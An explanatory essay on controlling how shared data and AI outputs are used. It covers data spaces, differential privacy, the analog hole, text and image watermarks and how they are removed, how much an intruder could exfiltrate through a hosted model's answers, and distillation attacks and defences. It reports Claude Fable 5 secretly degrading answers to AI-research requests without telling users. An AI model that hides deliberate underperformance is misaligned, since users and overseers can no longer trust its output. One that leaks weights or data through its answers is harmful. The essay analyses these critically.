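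The arrangement suits a single company because the company manages its employees' accounts and computers, but it is more awkward between organisations. Scalavino and colleagues imagined a hospital that sends patient files to biochemists at a drug research centre. The hospital's server has to verify which people there are biochemists, and the biochemists have to show their credentials to an outsider they may not trust. Readers without a connection can't open the files. Scalavino and colleagues proposed letting recipients choose among several authorities that meet the sender's criteria. This eases the problem of trust, but recipients still have to contact one of the authorities.

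The finer rules have also proved weak against a skilled reader. In 2016, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum completely removed Microsoft's protection from a Word document that they had permission only to view. They concluded that the system could enforce only all-or-nothing access. A program has to decrypt a document before displaying it, just as a DVD player has to decrypt a film.

In 2026, a software bug caused usage rules to fail without any attack. Microsoft lets companies label emails as confidential and set rules that keep its AI assistant, Copilot Chat, from processing them. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed a bug that let the assistant summarise such emails anyway. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) reported that customers first raised the problem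 on 21 January, and that Microsoft attributed it in a 3 February advisory to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Users could normally already read the messages in their own Sent Items and Drafts, so this was mainly a failure of usage control. The labels were still attached to the emails, but one program did not act on them properly. Microsoft had written the email service, the labelling system and the assistant, so the conditions for enforcing a usage rule were about as favourable as they can be. When data moves between companies, many more programs have to read the label correctly.

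### European data spaces

A data space is a network in which companies keep their data on their own systems and exchange it through software called a connector. European designs use a standard language, the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), to express rules for how data may be used, and connectors can negotiate these rules automatically before any data moves.

The International Data Spaces Association's *4.1.6 Usage Control*, part of the reference design for data-sharing networks, says that usage control works only where the recipient's system is already trusted and cannot create that trust. As long as administrators have access to the machines, it says, theft by a malicious partner is "almost impossible to prevent". Even so, the association expects technical enforcement to gradually replace contracts and organisational rules.

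Catena-X, the car industry's data space, shows how far that has come. Its 2025 standard, *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange v1.0.0*, requires every usage policy to name at least a framework agreement and a purpose. The connector verifies the agreement through a digital credential that a company receives when it commits to the common rules. The purpose has no such credential, and the recipient only has to consent to it, as Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies in Catena-X* explains.

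One of the standard purposes allows a company to use data for quality analyses and to notify customers or suppliers affected by a defect. A parts maker might share its defect rates with a car maker on these terms. If the car maker's purchasing department then used the figures to demand a lower price, that would break the contract, but the connector would not detect it. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies And Contract Definition* states that usage policies currently "aren't technically enforced" and rest on legal agreements.

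Eclipse EDC's *Control Plane* describes how a widely used open-source connector turns policies into checks when a company browses the catalogue, negotiates a contract or starts a transfer. For a continuing feed, such as live data from a factory, the provider can keep checking whether the recipient still holds a required certificate, and can end the feed if it doesn't. Park and Sandhu described this kind of ongoing control, which works because the provider still has data to withhold. Once the recipient has a complete file, the provider's connector has no transfer left to stop.

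Other projects divide the work in a similar way. *PAE*, the policy module of the EU project DS2, can remove fields or anonymise data before sending it. When no software can carry out a rule, the module logs the rule with the contract for accountability. The International Data Spaces Association has defined 21 classes of usage policy, but according to its *IDS Usage Control Policies*, one connector built to the association's design implemented only nine.

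Even the rules that software could enforce are difficult to set up. Pampus and Heisel (2025), in *Towards Consistent Policy Enforcement in Dataspaces*, found that participants still lacked a consistent understanding of what control over their data meant across different systems. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval and Natural Language Driven Data* (2026) identifies manual policy configuration as a significant barrier to wider use. Better tools may well solve that problem, but they would not enable a connector to monitor what happens inside the recipient's company.

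### Bringing the analysis to the data

The provider can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the data and letting others send queries. Scalavino and colleagues mention an early file server that did all the processing itself and gave users only partial views of the data. *Designing Data Spaces* (2025) also recommends remote processing to reduce the exposure of sensitive data to outsiders.

OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built in 2020 to study Covid-19, applies the idea to the records of family doctors in England. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for the doctors. A researcher writes the analysis code on their own computer and tests it on made-up data. The platform then runs the code on the real records, and the researcher sees summary tables and charts but cannot browse the patients' files. Before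 the results are released, trained staff check them for small numbers that might identify someone. One of the platform's first studies covered 17 million adults and identified which of them were at greater risk of dying from Covid-19.

Rules about deletion and forwarding matter much less here because the researcher never receives the records. Purpose is also easier to check, because OpenSAFELY publishes the code that researchers run and anyone can compare it with the approved study. Reviewers can see if a vaccine study starts counting abortions, though they still can't know what the researcher intends.

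This arrangement requires patients to trust whoever runs the platform. A malicious researcher could write code that hides a patient's details in the last decimal places of an ordinary-looking result, and a busy checker might miss it. Checking also takes skilled staff, so this approach costs more than emailing a file. The released results are themselves copies, which anyone can use for any purpose.

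### A budget for what the results reveal

Results that look harmless on their own can reveal private information about a person when someone combines them. Suppose a clinic reports that 12 of its patients have HIV, and the next day reports 13. Anyone who knows that Anna was the only patient who joined between the two reports now knows her diagnosis. A checker who sees only one of the two figures would have no reason to object.

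**Differential privacy**, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, addresses this by adding random noise to each answer and tracking how much all the answers together could reveal, measured by a number called epsilon (ε). An answer satisfies differential privacy if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. When ε is small, each possible answer is about as likely with Anna's record as without it. The ε values for separate answers add up, so a provider can set a total limit and stop answering when it is reached.

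For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If the clinic spends 0.5 on each count, the answer is off by 2 on average, so a true count of 13 might come out as 11 or 16. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna is among the patients with HIV. The table shows how confident repeated counts could make the observer in the worst case:

| Counts answered at ε = 0.5 each | Total ε | Highest possible confidence |
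|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |

With a total budget of 1, the clinic would have to stop after two counts. It could answer 20 queries by using only 0.05 on each, but the average error would then be 20. An error that large would make a count of 13 useless, though it would hardly matter in a national count of 50,000. Differential privacy therefore works much better for large populations than for a single clinic.

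Choosing the budget is a policy decision, and organisations under pressure to publish accurate figures tend to choose a large budget. The US Census Bureau allowed a total budget of about ε = 19.6 for the 2020 figures used to draw voting districts. At that level the worst-case guarantee is very weak, although a realistic attacker may learn far less than the worst case allows.

The budget also limits only what the answers reveal about an individual. An insurer could still use accurate statistics to raise prices for a whole neighbourhood. Many recipients need more than statistics. The billing company has to know what each patient owes, which it can't learn from noisy averages.

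## What is the analog hole, and does it apply to what a model writes?

The **analog hole** is a gap in copy protection that exists because people can only use a film, a song or a text in a form they can also record. An AI model's answers have the same weakness, because the customer has to be able to read them.

The term "analog hole" comes from older televisions, which could not accept a digital signal. A set-top box unscrambled the film and sent it to the television over an analog cable, as a continuously varying voltage. A recorder on the same cable could convert the signal back into an unprotected digital file. The Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade association, used the term in this narrow sense in its report to the US Senate, *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002). Today people also use it for filming a screen with a camera.

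### Why closing the hole meant regulating every recorder

The studios wanted to hide a watermark in their films, a faint pattern that viewers don't notice but a detector can find. Unlike encryption, a watermark remains when a film is sent through an analog cable. But it prevents copying only if the recorder detects it and stops recording, and ordinary recorders did neither. The MPAA therefore told the Senate that the plan would need a government mandate to make "all analog to digital converters recognize and respond to the watermark".

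An analog-to-digital converter turns a varying signal, such as a sound or a voltage, into numbers. McCullagh (2002), in *Hollywood wants to plug "analog hole," regulate A-D converters*, reproduced an essay by Cory Doctorow on how far a mandate regulating these converters would reach. Phones, scanners, thermometers and seismographs all contain them, and two converters with the same speed and precision are largely interchangeable. If the law exempted scientific instruments, people could build unrestricted recorders from the exempt parts. Doctorow's point about interchangeable parts is hard to answer, although he was campaigning against the plan and some of his examples are far-fetched, such as a phone that cuts off a call near a stereo.

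The industry first tried to agree voluntarily on a watermark. According to the MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002), most directors of the body that licensed DVD protection supported one candidate that summer. The choice had to be unanimous, but the two directors from the computer industry voted against that candidate.

In December 2005 Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced a narrower mandate in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005*. It would have required consumer devices that record or digitise analog video to obey two marks, CGMS-A (a code that travels alongside the picture) and VEIL (a pattern within the picture). Studios could have used the marks to forbid all copying of a DVD or a pay-per-view film. Companies that sold devices without the technology would have risked damages of up to $2,500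 per device, and repeat offenders who acted for profit could have gone to prison for ten years.

The bill exempted professional equipment and any recorder sold before the law took effect, so someone determined to copy could have bought an unrestricted recorder second-hand. It also seems not to have covered a camcorder pointed at a cinema screen, since a camcorder takes in light rather than a video signal. Closing these gaps would have required regulating far more ordinary electronics.

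Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, asked the company behind VEIL for its technical specification. He wrote in Princeton CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006) that the company wanted $10,000 and a promise not to discuss the contents. Even if he had agreed, he would have learned only how the detector worked, not how VEIL put marks into video.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Analog Hole* (2006) records a June 2006 hearing at which both sides made their arguments. Dan Glickman, the head of the MPAA, warned of massive copyright infringement. Gary Shapiro, who represented electronics makers, replied that, according to VEIL's own documents, one version of the mark failed 42% of the time and visibly changed 29% of test clips. A lawyer for the video recorder company TiVo said that nobody had shown any lost revenue from the analog hole. The most telling evidence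 came from the studios' side, where Chris Cookson of Warner Brothers had written that the technologies were "not intended to resist determined commercial pirates" and would only show ordinary customers when they were going beyond what was allowed. That aim was realistic given the record of copy protection, but it was a weak reason to redesign every recorder.

The House sent the *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005* to its Judiciary Committee on the day the bill was introduced, and GovInfo's page on the bill lists no later action.

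### What carries over to a model's answers

The analog hole would be even harder to close for text, because a person can copy a written answer by hand. A provider could block copying and pasting in its own app, but customers could still photograph the screen or remember what they read.

A film loses some quality when someone records it from a cable or a screen. The studios worried in 2006 because this loss happens only once, and every later digital copy is identical to that first recording. Text can be copied without any loss, even the first time. If a model writes a program that schedules hospital appointments, the program runs just as well after someone retypes it. A fact or a plan usually keeps its value even in different words. There are exceptions, such as poems, but companies mostly pay for model output that is still useful when reworded.

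The analogy is also weaker because a film is fixed, while a model can keep producing new outputs. One clean copy of a film gives everyone the whole film, and they no longer need the studio. A customer who publishes a model's answer releases only that answer, so anyone with a different question still has to ask the model. Much of a hosted model's value therefore lies in answers it has not yet produced.

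This is no help once a confidential document or dangerous instructions have left in an answer.

### How much information can the answers carry?

The length of the answers limits how much information can leave through them. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An answer of 500 tokens can therefore carry at most:

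500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits, or about one kilobyte

Suppose an intruder has taken over a hosted model and uses its answers to smuggle information out of the provider's servers. The table shows the fewest answers the intruder would need.

| What the intruder wants | Size | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 1 (16 tokens are enough) |
| A page of patient notes | 3 kilobytes | 3 |
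| A sensitive file | 1 megabyte | About 1,000 |
| The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | About 1 billion |

At one answer per second, the file would take about 17 minutes and the weights about 30 years. These are best cases for the intruder because they assume 16.6 bits per token. To reach that rate, the model would have to pick every token as if at random, and the result would look like gibberish. Normal English carries perhaps a quarter as much information per token, because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. An intruder who wanted the answers to look innocent would therefore need several times as many answers.

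A cap on how much text each customer receives is therefore a useful defence against theft of the weights through the model's answers. A cap on the provider's total output is much less useful, because the largest services send out more than a billion answers a day, and an intruder who controlled a large share of them could get the weights out quickly. No practical cap would protect a short secret such as a password.

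The cap also does little to protect the model's abilities. Copying the weights exactly takes the billion answers, but a rival only needs a model that does the same work about as well, and two models with entirely different weights can both write good code. The rival usually starts with a capable model of its own, so it needs the answers only for what that model lacks.

Imitating a model can take far less information than copying its weights. If a rival had a million candidate versions of its own model and wanted the one that behaved most like the provider's, 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle identify it, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Real training is far less efficient, but 100,000 full-length answers are a substantial set of worked examples, and they carry at most about 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the weights. Distillation is therefore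 a practical threat even when a rival can collect far too little output to copy the weights.

### The music watermark challenge

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to recognise its content later. Watermarks are better suited to this than to preventing copying, which is what the studios wanted them for, for reasons the music industry had already discovered.

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music companies, planned players that would check songs for a watermark and block some unauthorised copies. In September 2000 it invited the public to attack four candidate watermarks. Contestants had about three weeks to make a marked song pass as unmarked without spoiling its sound. SDMI didn't explain how the watermarks worked, but contestants could use an automated checker to find out whether an attempt had succeeded.

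Felten's group at Princeton, with colleagues elsewhere, defeated all four marks. Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that the checker confirmed each success. The checker was also meant to judge sound quality, and SDMI's expert listeners later approved the sound of the group's two entries against one of the marks. The researchers turned down a share of the prize money because accepting it would have required them to keep their findings secret. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, SDMI made the legal threat against Felten under the DMCA over this work. The group still published the paper later in 2001.

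Craver and colleagues noted that real pirates would have more information than the contestants did. Every player in SDMI's scheme would need its own detector, and a pirate could buy a player and study the detector. In *Princeton Team Cracks SDMI*, Felten told InternetNews that watermarks could work in some applications but not in a public scheme like this one. A provider that uses a watermark only for tracing has an advantage because it can keep the detector to itself.

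### How a watermark hides in text

A watermark can be hidden in a model's text because the model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word. In one common design, a secret key and the previous token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

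In a passage of 200 tokens by a human author, about 100 should be green. The odds of the detector finding 130 by chance are less than one in 50,000. Shorter passages give weaker evidence, and an answer with only one correct wording can't carry a mark.

Editing weakens the signal quickly. In this design, changing a token disturbs the check for that token and the check for the next. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 56% of the checks remain intact, and the surplus of 30 green tokens shrinks to about 17. Roughly one in a hundred unmarked passages would have a surplus that large by chance.

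OpenAI's tests of its own text watermark show a similar weakness. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages. After a quarter of the words were changed, it caught 17%.

### Is a permanent watermark possible?

Better engineering can make a mark harder to remove, but there appears to be a limit. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks, which survive only certain kinds of change, from strong ones, which nobody with realistic computing power can remove without clearly damaging the content. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

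1. The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

The proof starts from the requirement that a useful detector rarely flag unmarked text, which means marked answers must be a small fraction of all the good answers to a question. An attacker who keeps moving from one good answer to another will almost certainly reach an unmarked one, without knowing the key or even which watermark the provider uses. The final answer doesn't have to mean the same as the first. For example, a student hiding the origin of an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

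Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three published text watermarks, using text from a small open model. On average, the attack reduced the evidence for each watermark below the usual detection threshold. GPT-4 judged the text quality and preferred the originals only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale where −1 meant a strong preference for the original. These scores covered only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the attack failed.

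The assumptions hold better for some texts than for others. Many people can tell whether a school essay is still good after a few changes, but few can tell whether a long mathematical proof is still correct, and a small change to a complex program may break it. Someone who buys answers because they can't do the work may be unable to check a changed version. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can use a capable model to judge the changes, since checking an answer is usually easier than writing it. If so, removing marks will get easier as models improve, which seems likely for most everyday text but less certain for work that models can barely do.

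Weak marks are still useful because many people will copy an answer without editing it. A developer who wants to keep AI-written text out of its training data can filter out whatever still carries a mark. As with the recorders in the 2005 bill, this works only if the developer is willing to look for the mark and obey it.

### Watermarks in use in 2026

Image watermarks are much more advanced than text watermarks. An image has millions of pixels, and a generator can adjust many of them without visible effect, while a short text offers only a few hundred word choices. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides its mark in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that by May 2026 Google had counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos. DeepMind researchers found that a version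 for partner companies recognised 99.72% of marked images under the worst alterations they tested and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones.

OpenAI added SynthID, a hidden mark, to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. It also attaches signed information about a file's origin. A screenshot or a change of format can remove this information, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges, but the hidden mark is more likely to survive.

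In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to the public. It recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. A file with no detected mark may still be AI-generated, because it may come from another company's model or have lost its mark through editing. Google limits daily use and forbids automated bulk checks. These limits make sense after the SDMI challenge, because unlimited access to a detector helps people who want to defeat it.

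Text marks are only now reaching ordinary users, largely because the EU AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported in October that OpenAI would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and that businesses using its models through the API could choose to have their text marked. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI describes the technology as early, with "significant limitations", and offers researchers access to the detector first.

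These marks are meant to show that a model produced a text. To enforce a usage restriction, a provider also needs to know which customer received the text, so each customer would need a different mark. Checking for more marks makes a false match more likely. If a provider tested a leaked passage against the marks of 1,000 customers, with a 1% chance of a false match for each, it would expect about ten innocent customers to match. A much stricter test would solve this, but it would need longer passages and miss more real leaks. If nobody has edited the passage, the provider's logs may be better evidence, because they show which account received those exact words.

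## Can a provider stop customers from training rival models on its model's answers?

A provider can make this slower and more expensive but can't fully prevent it. Distillation takes place on the customer's computers, so a rule against it is by itself only the customer's promise. The provider's advantage is that it sees every request and can refuse the next one. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, worked hard to use that advantage.

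### How a student model learns from a teacher

Distillation involves two models, which researchers call the teacher and the student. Someone sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves its answers, and trains the student to write those answers itself. The student works through each answer token by token. At every step it gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

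loss = −Σ ln p(tₖ | question, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Here tₖ is the k-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave it. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with 80% adds only 0.2. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for questions nobody sent to the teacher.

In the version Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student also learned from the probabilities of the options the teacher did not pick. If a teacher wrote "fracture" but gave "sprain" almost the same probability, the student could learn that the two are easy to confuse. Customers of a hosted model usually get only the finished text, so a student model learns less from each example.

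The text teaches a student model much more if it includes the reasoning. Suppose three doctors have 14 appointments each, one patient in six cancels, and the question is how many patients turn up. The answer "35" alone gives the student one number to imitate, and the next question will have a different one. A worked answer shows that 3 × 14 is 42, that a sixth of 42 is 7, and that 42 − 7 is 35. Each of these steps is easy to learn and useful elsewhere. The student also learns to write out such steps, which helps it with new problems. Today's strongest models write long texts of this kind, called reasoning traces, before they answer, and rivals want these traces most.

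In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured how much the reasoning adds. The teacher was an open model with 14 billion parameters. The student, a model half that size, trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 questions in maths, programming and general writing.

| | Maths test | Programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Student trained on answers with reasoning | 67.8% | 91.5% |
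| Student trained on answers without reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% |

The student reached about 86% of the teacher's maths score with the reasoning and only 40% without it. In programming, the reasoning made no real difference. Jiang suggests this is because a program already contains the logic of its solution.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on maths. When Jiang stripped the reasoning, the teacher's score fell to 12.6%. A commercial model that reasons privately before answering should not have this problem, so the stripping may have damaged many of the answers. If so, the student learned partly from bad examples. Jiang also gives no score for the student before training, so the figures show only what reasoning adds, not how much the student gained overall.

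Older evidence suggests that a modest number of reasoning traces can be enough to train a rival model. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites the O1 Journey project, in which a model trained on tens of thousands of traces outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a particular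 company with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". That is weak evidence, because the number of requests shows how hard a company tried to collect answers,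 but not how much those answers improved its models.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
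| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. The periods differ a lot in length. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. The totals also include some requests that did not produce new training answers. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

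Anthropic also found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had sent their own users' conversations to Claude, a foreign competitor's model, probably without the users knowing. One engineer, who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

Anthropic's next announcement, in October, was more encouraging for providers. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower".

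Anthropic made this measurement itself and can count only the harvesting it detects. If some campaigns have become better at avoiding detection, the true reduction is smaller. The figure also measures the amount of text extracted, not the ability of the models that rivals train on it. A rival may not need the full reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that once a rival trains its student model further, summaries of the reasoning protect the original model less than they seem to, and mild tampering with answers loses its effect. A count of extracted reasoning tokens would miss a rival that worked from summaries and ordinary answers, which any customer can get.

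### What the defences cost honest customers

The simplest defence is to check who is buying. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity if it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because new ones replace them, so the company tries to identify the organisation behind a whole group of accounts. In February it also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Real students and new companies often have the least paperwork to show, but they now face the same checks.

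Providers also use classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of distillation. Jiang points out that a single request sent for distillation looks the same as any other. Anthropic looks for patterns across requests instead, such as tens of thousands of similar ones from many coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. But honest customers sometimes behave similarly. A hospital that tests its booking software with 50,000 nearly identical letters could look suspicious.

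Even a very accurate classifier will flag many innocent customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A classifier that flags 95% of the distillers' accounts and only 0.1% of the others would flag 950 distillers' accounts and 999 innocent ones, so more than half the flagged accounts would be innocent.

Classifiers also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic had to examine the Kimi user's exchanges to be able to describe what the user had exposed. A customer with confidential data has to accept that a provider looking for distillers may inspect that data.

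A third approach is to withhold the most useful parts of the output. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries instead of their models' full reasoning. Google's Gemini briefly showed its reasoning, and some prominent early research relied on it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google likely stopped because it feared distillation. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which researchers use to study how confident a model is.

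Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers harder for customers to check. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summaries can leave out key logical steps or introduce false statements. A doctor who asks why a model recommended a drug would then be checking an account that differs from how the model reached its answer. Developers might also have good reasons to correct or shorten earlier instructions or messages, but since Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't change any that come before Claude's hidden reasoning in a conversation.

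Altering the answers themselves harms customers most. Jiang tested a provider that gives deliberately wrong answers to 30% of questions. The student's maths score fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%, while the score for customers' answers fell from 78.4% to about 60%. Rewording the answers did no better. In its strongest form, it left the student slightly better at maths and broke some of the programs that customers received. Jiang's student trained on everything it was given, so a rival that threw out the wrong answers would probably do even better.

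The US agencies recommend a narrower version, in which the provider subtly alters its answers only for suspected distillers, so most customers would notice nothing. But in the million-account example, 999 honest customers would receive worse answers without warning, and some might use those answers in software or medical work.

### Can answers be useful to read but hard to learn from?

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed a more subtle kind of alteration. Like a text watermark, it uses the model's freedom to choose among several reasonable next tokens, some of which are worse for a student to learn from. The provider estimates the harm each token would do by testing it on a stand-in student of its own, and then adds this estimate to the token's usual score:

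new score = ln p(token) + λ × harm(token)

The number λ sets the strength of the defence. If "so" and "therefore" are initially equally likely, the harm score of "therefore" is higher by 1, and λ is 0.5, the teacher becomes about 1.65 times as likely to write "therefore" as "so". Over a long answer, many such small choices are supposed to produce text that is useful to a person but bad for training a student model.

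In practice the method also makes the model worse for customers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% at a setting that cut the teacher's by 20%, a drop few customers would accept. *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that the altered reasoning often became ungrammatical or got stuck repeating itself.

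Libon and colleagues then retested the method with about 5,200 school maths questions. Routine cleaning of the collected text, which required no extra requests or knowledge of the defence, was enough to produce a significantly better student than the original tests had reported. They argue that a claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies how many requests the attacker can send, how many different questions they have, and which features of the service they can use. Otherwise, companies and lawmakers may rely on protection that would fail against a capable rival, and neglect better options.

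Later methods try to avoid making the model worse for customers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished, so the teacher still gets the answer right. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) disrupts the style of the reasoning, and a paraphrasing program did not undo the effect. But that program is built on a language model from 2020, and a rival AI company would have far better tools for rewriting text. None of these methods seems likely to work for long against a company with its own advanced models and a strong motive.

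### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Many of these defences work better if customers don't know about them, but customers may object when they find out, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, revealed that the model would identify requests for help developing frontier language models and limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. This safeguard covered more than distillation and could have affected people doing ordinary AI research.

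Anthropic backed down after strong protest. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company telling the magazine Wired that "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize". Anthropic would now visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic also said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so a visible one must be robust and takes time to build. It said an invisible one could be launched quickly and aimed more narrowly, with "very few false positives", but gave no figure. The music industry's watermark contest lends the argument some support, because its automated checker gave attackers the kind of feedback a visible safeguard would, and they defeated all four marks.

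But a hidden limit also affects people whose answers it doesn't change. If Fable 5 gave a researcher a poor answer, they couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the limit had made the answer worse. Anyone comparing it with other models might publish a false result. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Visible refusals seem better for a company whose customers pay for reliable answers, even if rivals learn something from the refusals. The US agencies instead advised altering answers subtly, three months after Anthropic had apologised for a similar kind of secrecy.

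### How much do Chinese developers owe to distillation?

Distillation is a standard technique that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate". University researchers have also openly distilled companies' models. In 2023 a Stanford team trained its Alpaca model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The dispute is about distilling a model without its provider's permission. Whether a court would enforce a ban in the provider's terms is a separate question.

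It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. The US agencies argue that DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But Javaheri and colleagues note that the accusations made in early 2025 against DeepSeek over its R1 model met with a rebuttal and later resurfaced.

In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) wrote that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from American models, but called distillation "far from the only factor". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions.

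The best way to settle this would be to train the same model twice, with and without the harvested answers, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do that with their own models and data, and they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic says its research shows that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning. But Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing that their progress depends on American models. Its counts of the harvested answers may still be right, but its claims about their effect need more independent evidence than the counts do.

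### What would a 90% cut achieve?

A rival that can collect only a tenth as many answers usually keeps well over a tenth of the benefit, because a student model tends to improve most from its first examples. If every tenfold increase in examples adds five points to the student's test score, a 90% cut lowers the score by five points and a 99% cut lowers it by ten. The loss could be smaller for a company that already has more examples than it can use well. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested.

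A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left about 15 million, almost as many as all three companies had collected together, according to Anthropic's February report. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million, or 150 times as many as Jiang used. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's October figure refers to reasoning tokens, not whole exchanges, and skills such as completing long coding tasks may take far more examples to teach than school maths.

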